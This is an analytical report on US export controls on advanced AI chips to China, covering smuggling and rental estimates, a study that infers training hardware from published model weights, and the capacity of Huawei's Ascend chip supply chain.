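The rule's severity will depend on how BIS handles applications. BIS has promised to review them case by case rather than presume denial, but has not explained which factors will matter. It is also unclear what happens to a data centre that applies within the 90 days and receives no decision. If BIS approves most applications, the rule will do more to reveal who rents chips than to reduce the supply.

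The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year. That is more than four times Nvidia's licensed sales to China, annualised from its best quarter of 2026. The forecast may also include lost sales to other customers in the five countries, but it suggests that access through foreign data centres mattered far more to Chinese labs than the H200 licences did. Kress expected no effect on Nvidia's total revenue because other buyers were waiting for the chips.

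The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. This changes little in practice because BIS had never enforced it. The foundry checks remain and become stricter. If a chip's designer or its parent company is in China, in one of the five countries or in certain other places, a factory can no longer overcome the presumption just by certifying the transistor count. BIS generally has to have approved or authorised the designer.

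### Changes since November and bills in Congress

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them. On 23 November BIS added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China.

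A ministry can reverse a regulation as quickly as BIS reversed its policy on the H200, so many members of Congress want to put the limits into law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
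- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the stock of them.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making tools. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then apply the controls to foreign companies directly.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the AI Overwatch Act, updated during negotiations, that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. The version introduced in the House would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences. An earlier draft of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, from servicing restricted tools in China. Negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission.

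The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objected in March that tracking mechanisms built into chips were untested and might not be feasible. That objection is somewhat weaker since Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the US to use its software, which can track where processors are.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House as a standalone bill. The November rule controls the supply and use of physical chips, but it controls the rental of computing power only indirectly. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access itself, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

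None of these bills was law in early December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the three attached to it have a good chance. But similar provisions have failed at this stage before. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded lawmakers to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, from that year's defence bill.

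## How Chinese labs obtain foreign chips and computing power

Chinese labs bought foreign chips while US rules allowed it and rented others in data centres outside China. Some also allegedly used chips smuggled into China. Because chips of different generations vary so much in speed, Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. This unit compares each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100. An H20 counts as about 0.15 and a Blackwell B200 as about 2.3.

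### Chips bought legally

China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American restriction of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Their combined computing power was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which implies roughly 1.5 million H20s. Like TPP, H100-equivalents undervalue the H20 for inference. The chip's low arithmetic speed is a handicap for training, so a company could have plenty of H20s to serve its customers and still be short of chips to train its next model.

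Some Chinese companies also kept using chips they had bought before earlier bans. Moonshot said it used H800s for Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, more than two years after BIS stopped unlicensed sales of that chip to China.

The H200 has added less so far. Even in its best quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold only an estimated 96,000 H200s to China under license, each counted as one H100-equivalent. Those shipments have since halted, so the stock of legally imported chips is barely growing.

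### Computing power rented abroad

Renting chips in Malaysia can be almost as useful to a Chinese lab as owning them at home, because the lab can take its data to chips it can't import. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

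Such rentals were lawful for most of the period. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that US rules generally permitted them, except for certain uses and sanctioned customers. On 14 November, two days before BIS released the remote access rule, the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* still treated renting Blackwell chips abroad as legal. BIS says its rules were already stricter for data centres that gave more than half their capacity to one Chinese company.

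ByteDance is the clearest example of a large customer. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, were going into Malaysian data centres for its use. If they are B200s, they amount to about 82,000 H100-equivalents, not far below Nvidia's best quarter of H200 sales to the whole of China. Their combined performance is also more than 100 times the new rule's threshold of 12 million TPP.

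It is much harder to estimate the total for all Chinese customers. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports that Epoch AI estimated Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Many of those chips presumably serve non-Chinese customers. The article's figure for smuggled chips is more than four times Epoch AI's published estimate, so its Malaysian figure also warrants some caution.

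Jefferies forecasts that the new rules could cost Nvidia at least $44 billion in sales in a year. That is equivalent to about 630,000 Blackwell chips at about $70,000 each, the price of ByteDance's chips, though some of the lost sales may be to non-Chinese customers.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China at the time. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies used remotely.

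The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 such chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China. It then scales the result up to include undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of all cases are discovered. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

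The other calculation starts from the Chinese grey market, which reporters can observe because reselling these chips is legal inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median result is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

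The two medians agree, which is mildly reassuring, but both depend on guesses. A detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%, and Epoch AI considers both rates plausible. Two cases, one over servers from the American company Supermicro and the other over chips imported by Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion, measured in H100-equivalents.

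In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports, and the case has not reached a verdict. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but interprets other passages to mean that at least half of the total did.

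Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, though all the ranges overlap:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

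All three estimates draw on work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, so they are not independent. Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model of the grey market, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's total is higher in H100-equivalents than in chips because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Trade statistics offer a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't require guessing a detection rate. When one country exports goods to another, both record the shipment, and the two figures should roughly agree. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found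 In Chinese AI Models*, the analysis concluded that the figures were consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips between April 2024 and June 2025.

At about $31,000 per chip, the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, since customs offices can classify or value the same goods differently. The 100,000 also can't be added to the 660,000, because some of the same servers are probably included in both figures.

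The shipments that researchers and customs officers have traced are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that analyses trade and company records, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within about six months. In October, The Straits Times reported that Malaysian customs had linked one syndicate to five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million) (*AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*). These cases show that smuggling continues, but together they come to only about 1% of the value that the trade statistics suggest. The large totals depend on inference and on allegations that courts have yet to test.

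### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on its Entity List in November, runs data centres with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's inspections found servers containing the equivalent of 86,000. Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled but allowed that none may have gone to China.

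The Information, a technology news site, later made a much larger allegation, that a network linked to Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The number is more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, so if it is right, that estimate is probably too low. The Information reported that the chips were mostly H100s and H200s, whereas Epoch AI assumed that 80% of the missing chips were B200s.

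Nvidia says Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that its representatives have inspected them. That doesn't account for the 50,000 missing processors, but they aren't necessarily in China. Singapore says it is still investigating the company. Chinese customers may also have used some of Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia remotely, which would count as renting computing power and may have been legal.

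### The traces that chips leave in published weights

These figures don't show which labs used the chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026 by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, investigates that question from the models themselves. It concludes that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the payments company Ant Group began on Blackwell-class hardware.

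Before training starts, software sets the model's weights to numbers that look random, a step called initialisation. A generator calculates these numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. PyTorch, a common framework for building AI models, divides the calculation among parallel workers on the chip. The number of workers depends on how many processor cores the chip has.

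The number of workers determines where each random number goes. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, and positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. The arrangement therefore reveals the number of cores in the chip, which is 132 for the H100 and H200, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

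Training overwrites most of the original numbers, but a few survive, for example in rows of weights for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core count to find the ones that reproduced these remnants. He calculated that with so many attempts, the best accidental match would reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

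He also ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly changed the remaining eight, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none of the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, but the B300 failed to reproduce them. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3.

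The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which showed the same 152 cores as Kimi K3.

AMD's MI300X chip is the only alternative explanation that DePue identified. It normally has 304 active cores, but it produces the same arrangement if an operator switches off all but 148 or 152 of them. He could rule this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values that would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The possibility remains for the other five models, but someone would have had to switch off about half the cores on every chip used in the initialisation, for no obvious reason. The MI300X also requires a licence for export to China.

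### How many Blackwells the labs needed

DePue estimated how many chips each training run would have needed if the type of chip that initialised the model also trained it. He multiplied the number of parameters used per token by the number of training tokens and by six to approximate the total FLOP. He then divided this by the FLOP a Blackwell can perform in two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash) at 35% of its rated speed.

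| Model | Type of chip that fits the trace | Best estimate | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 250 to 4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 750 to 6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 to 8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | 500 to 600 | 200 to 2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 400 to 6,500 |

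Kimi K3.1 Pro, the sixth model, has the same seed as K3 and is probably K3 with more post-training, so it doesn't count as a separate run.

The same formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. That supports the formula, but nobody outside the labs knows how long the newer models took to train or how efficiently their training used the chips. Other accounts of the study give higher figures, such as 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs. DePue seems to have revised his estimates, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* says the study expresses little confidence in them.

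Even the higher figures are small compared with what the three channels could supply. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia would be enough to do all five runs simultaneously three times over. A small fraction of the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would also be enough, so the number of chips a run needed can't show which channel the lab used.

The remote access rule would affect training runs like those in the table, because its threshold equals about 330 B200s and the best estimate for every model is higher. With only 330 chips, a run like Kimi K3's would take at least a year.

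### What the traces leave open

The trace identifies the type of chip that created a model's first weights. Creating them is a tiny part of the work, so in principle a lab could do it on a Blackwell and then train the model on other hardware. But a lab with a large Hopper cluster would have little reason to start on a different type of chip. Blackwell training is therefore the more likely explanation, though the study doesn't claim to prove it.

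The weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the lab got access to them. A Blackwell chip in a Thai data centre leaves the same trace as one smuggled into China, so the study does not establish that any company broke export rules.

By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he hasn't named them, and both companies compete with the labs in question. The bit-for-bit match for V4-Flash should be easy to check, since the weights are public and anyone can rent a B300.

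Some Chinese labs appear not to have switched to Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and the start-up StepFun all showed Hopper traces. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in it. It is hard to tell from a Hopper trace whether a lab obtained its chips legally, because the H800, which Nvidia could once sell freely to China, has the same number of cores as the restricted H100.

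The method works only on published weights, so it can't be used on Qwen4-Max and other closed models. DePue found no trace in the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have used different software or removed the evidence, and labs that now know about the method can easily do the same.

### Claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot

Before the study appeared, US officials and reporters had accused both companies of using Blackwells. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand of them, citing six unnamed sources, who described a smuggling operation. Nvidia called such reports far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

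A senior Trump administration official went further in February 2026, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and expected DeepSeek to remove signs of American hardware from the model. DePue's results for the V4 models support the claim about the type of chip, but they neither support nor contradict the claim about Inner Mongolia, which matters most for deciding whether the chips were smuggled.

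On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He cited American intelligence but published no technical evidence. Kimi K3's trace fits the GB300 and the GB200 equally well. If Moonshot did all its training in Thailand, it may have acted legally. Bringing the servers into China would have required a US licence, and there are no reports that anyone received one.

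The Vanguard has reported that Blackwell B300 chips were found on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. If the report is correct, some Blackwell chips have reached China, but that would not show that DeepSeek or Moonshot used smuggled chips.

### First effects of the tighter rules

Earlier restrictions suggest that buyers react quickly and that closing one channel shifts some demand to another. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million worth of chips in one day in March 2025, probably in anticipation of the April restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. After BIS stopped sales of the H20 that April, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips within about three months, the Financial Times found. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents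 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 and attributes part of the increase to the tighter rules.

The November rule could have a similar effect on rented chips. Replacing a rented cluster with smuggled chips is harder, though, because someone has to move thousands of chips into China, then house and power them there. The arrests, the seizures in Malaysia and the new Entity List entries also make smuggling riskier than it was in 2025.

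The spare capacity that Bloomberg found in Asian data centres is an early sign that the rule is reducing supply. Operators may legally continue most existing rentals until 17 February 2027, so idle chips in November suggest that some operators became cautious well before they had to. Recently opened capacity would also stand idle, because the grace period doesn't cover new rentals.

The delays at Z.ai that Reuters reported in November support the same conclusion. Z.ai may have been more exposed than its rivals, because its newest readable models still showed Hopper traces, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had apparently found a way to use Blackwells months before the rule. But the rule was only days or weeks old at the time, and a shortage usually takes longer than that to delay a finished product. Growing customer demand and China's own limits on H200 imports could explain the delays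 at least as well. The end of the grace period in February will be a better test.

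## What Chinese-made chips can supply

Chinese labs that lose their rented Nvidia chips will need more chips made in China. The research firm IDC estimated that domestic chips had 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, according to testimony to Congress by Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution. Huawei accounted for about half of that share.

Huawei designs the Ascend chips but depends on other companies to make the processors, supply the memory and join the two. The stage with the lowest output, at present probably memory, limits how many chips can be finished.

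### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Rubin

Huawei sells its newest chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same processor but different memory, to suit the two stages of inference. In the first stage, prefill, a chip processes the user's whole prompt, which mostly requires arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer piece by piece, which mostly requires fast memory. The 950PR, for prefill, has cheap memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei calls it a form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Epoch AI infers from its speed and a purported photograph that it is closer to the memory in phones. The 950DT, for decode and training, has faster memory.

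Xu (2025) announced the 950DT's specifications in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at a Huawei conference. The table compares them with those of Nvidia's Rubin. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| | 950DT as announced | 950DT in Huawei's cabinet | Nvidia Rubin | Rubin relative to announced 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (petaFLOPS) | 1 | 0.92 | 17.5 | 17.5 times |
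| 4-bit arithmetic (petaFLOPS) | 2 | 1.78 | 35 | 17.5 times |
| Memory (GB) | 144 | 96 | 288 | 2 times |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 4 | 4 | about 22 | 5.5 times |
| Links to other chips, both directions (TB/s) | 2 | 1.68 | 3.6 | 1.8 times |

Rubin's arithmetic speeds come from iXBT's *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware also gives 50 petaFLOPS for Rubin at 4 bits, but only for inference. Its figure for dense calculations, 35 petaFLOPS, is the fairer one to compare.

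The third column comes from Huawei's product page, which gives totals for a cabinet of 64 chips. Lockwood, who maintains a technical reference on Ascend chips, lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 and 28 processor cores. The cabinet's speeds match the 32-core version almost exactly. Chipmakers often switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip, so fully working processors may be scarce. Huawei could also have chosen fewer cores to save power.

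In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. It compares better with Nvidia's newer B300 per dollar than per chip, if Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300 are right. At those prices, the two chips would have equal memory speed per dollar, but the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

Xu planned to release Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, in late 2027, but Huawei now expects to release the 960DT in the first quarter of that year. Its memory would be faster than the B200's, at 9.6 terabytes per second, but its 8-bit speed would be less than half the B200's.

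Cambricon, the best-known of the other designers, aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also design AI chips. All four compete with Huawei for memory, and Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon also needs the same factory lines as Huawei.

### Fabrication at SMIC

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It uses an older type and exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. This takes longer, costs more and creates more opportunities for defects. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the process TSMC uses for Rubin.

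Chan says the repeated exposures severely reduce yield, the share of chips that work, but gives no figure. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with a simple model:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, only 12% of 800 mm² processors would work at the same defect density. Huawei reduced its AI processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) from about 665 mm² in the older Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950. By the same calculation, the yield, or share of dies that work, rises from 18% to 35%, so SMIC gets twice as much working silicon from each wafer, the disc on which it prints the dies. The 70% is an assumption, and switching off faulty cores would save some of the dies counted here as lost.

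Chan considers fabrication the main near-term bottleneck, while Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis think it is memory. Part of the disagreement may come from whether wafer production is counted per year or per month. Chan cites a Nikkei report that Chinese chipmakers want to increase advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

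The monthly figures are more plausible. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and 20,000 wafers would produce only about 6 million working phone processors, even at a 70% yield. At a 35% yield, a wafer would produce roughly 50 working Ascend 950 dies, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need some 43,000 wafers, less than one month of SMIC's capacity.

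According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by Taiwan's TSMC and would use them up within nine months.

### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American restrictions of December 2024. SemiAnalysis counted 11.4 million from Samsung, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for only about 1.6 million chips, before packaging losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

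CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is the most important potential replacement. In October it was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% for South Korea's SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

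Stacking magnifies small differences in quality. If a stack has eight layers and one bad layer or joint ruins it, raising the success rate for each layer from 85% to 96% increases the share of working stacks from 27% to 72%. CXMT could therefore increase its output quickly if it solved a few manufacturing problems. SemiAnalysis expects it to expand HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028.

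In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. XMC, a smaller manufacturer, had been building a production line since early 2024 with no confirmed output. Epoch AI assumes in its model that CXMT and XMC will supply enough memory for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, which now looks optimistic. Huawei may have other sources, because it designs its own HBM and does not disclose who makes it. A new Huawei design is on the draft programme of a major chip conference in February 2027, but unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) notes that the design's manufacturer and yield are unknown.

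Huawei has reportedly told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to obtain that memory themselves. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays this from The Information, which also quoted a Shenzhen broker as saying that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a 36-gigabyte stack, the 288 gigabytes in a 960DT would cost about $32,000, more than Epoch AI's assumed price for an entire 950DT. The Information's report relies on anonymous sources, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

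The shortage has already raised prices. In September, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had increased the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%.

### Packaging

A packaging company mounts the processor dies and the memory on a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. If this step fails, working processors and scarce memory may both be lost. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages succeed.

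Packaging is one of the Chinese industry's strengths, because firms such as JCET and Tongfu have done it for foreign customers for decades. Huawei will depend on it to meet its plan to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process is expected to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

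Huawei plans to stack its Ascend processor dies from 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Heat and faulty dies make this much harder for a large AI chip than for a phone processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to start stacking processors in 2028, using denser dies.

### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei makes up part of the difference by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's Blackwell rack links 72 chips. Each 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei's system has about five times as many chips, so it performs almost twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as the Nvidia rack, according to SemiAnalysis.

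The larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD uses the 950DT. Xu announced a version with 8,192 chips, but Huawei's product page lists a maximum of 1,024. At the speeds listed there, 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets provide about 940 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, compared with 1,260 for one Rubin rack of 72 chips. But the Huawei system has almost five times as much memory, which helps it serve very large models.

The extra chips use a lot of power. A Huawei cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts to deliver 59 petaFLOPS. A Blackwell rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts to deliver more than 320 petaFLOPS, so it does about four times as much arithmetic per kilowatt.

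More chips and cables also mean more failures. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would have a failure about every five hours, while the roughly 470 Rubins needed to match its 8-bit speed would have one about every four days. Each failure can interrupt a training run unless the software works around it. Xu claims that Huawei has made its optical connections 100 times more reliable, but that doesn't prevent chips from failing.

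In Huawei's largest system, data sent between distant chips has to pass through several shared connections, which can become congested. The system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. Its median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. The table converts the Ascend chips into H100-equivalents, counting an Ascend 950 as about 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8.

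| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which comes to 23 million H100-equivalents. At the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's share is 6%. In 2025 it was perhaps 7%, if all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs and Nvidia's averaged two H100-equivalents each. Huawei could therefore almost double the number of chips it makes and still fall further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia's newer chips are much faster.

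More than 40% of Huawei's total for 2026 depends on foreign memory. Without that memory, the share falls to about 2%. Cambricon's 500,000 chips would add only about one percentage point even if each were as fast as an Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

Forecasts for 2026 differ by a factor of five. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) predicted a fall to about 300,000 Ascends unless smuggling or CXMT filled the gap in HBM. Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million. The two are closer than they look, because Epoch AI expects Chinese production and new smuggling to supply enough HBM for only 320,000 chips. The rest of its total comes from the 950PR, which probably needs no HBM, and from chips that use older memory. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

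Some reports count dies instead of finished chips. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg reported a plan for about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips. Bloomberg's report also implies that Huawei made about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, half of Epoch AI's figure. Such a difference would be expected if one source counted dies and the other counted chips.

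### Running and training models

Chinese chips are already good enough to serve customers. On 1 December, DeepSeek published data on its V4.1 Flash model running on Ascend 950DTs, along with the code it uses. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each chip earned about 118 yuan ($17) an hour, 37% as much as an unnamed competing chip, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that the 950DT handled prompts at 33% of the competitor's rate and generated text at 42% of it.

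TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the competitor as a Blackwell-class chip. The result is therefore better than the arithmetic speeds suggest, since the 950DT has less than a quarter of a B200's 8-bit speed. Its memory is half as fast as the B200's, so H100-equivalents understate its value for inference, as they do the H20's. However, DeepSeek adapted V4.1 Flash to Huawei's hardware, so other models may run less well on it. The published data also omit the chips' price and electricity use.

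Much of the performance came from software. Most AI programs control Nvidia chips through Nvidia's CUDA platform, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A lab that switches from CUDA to CANN has to adapt the small programs that do the arithmetic and those that move data between chips. DeepSeek's improvements, which included spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32, increased each chip's output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second.

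On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its programming tools. One of them, TileLang, lets engineers write a program once and translate it for different chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, and possibly in 2027. For now DeepSeek is adding support for CANN while keeping CUDA, and the inference code published in December supports both.

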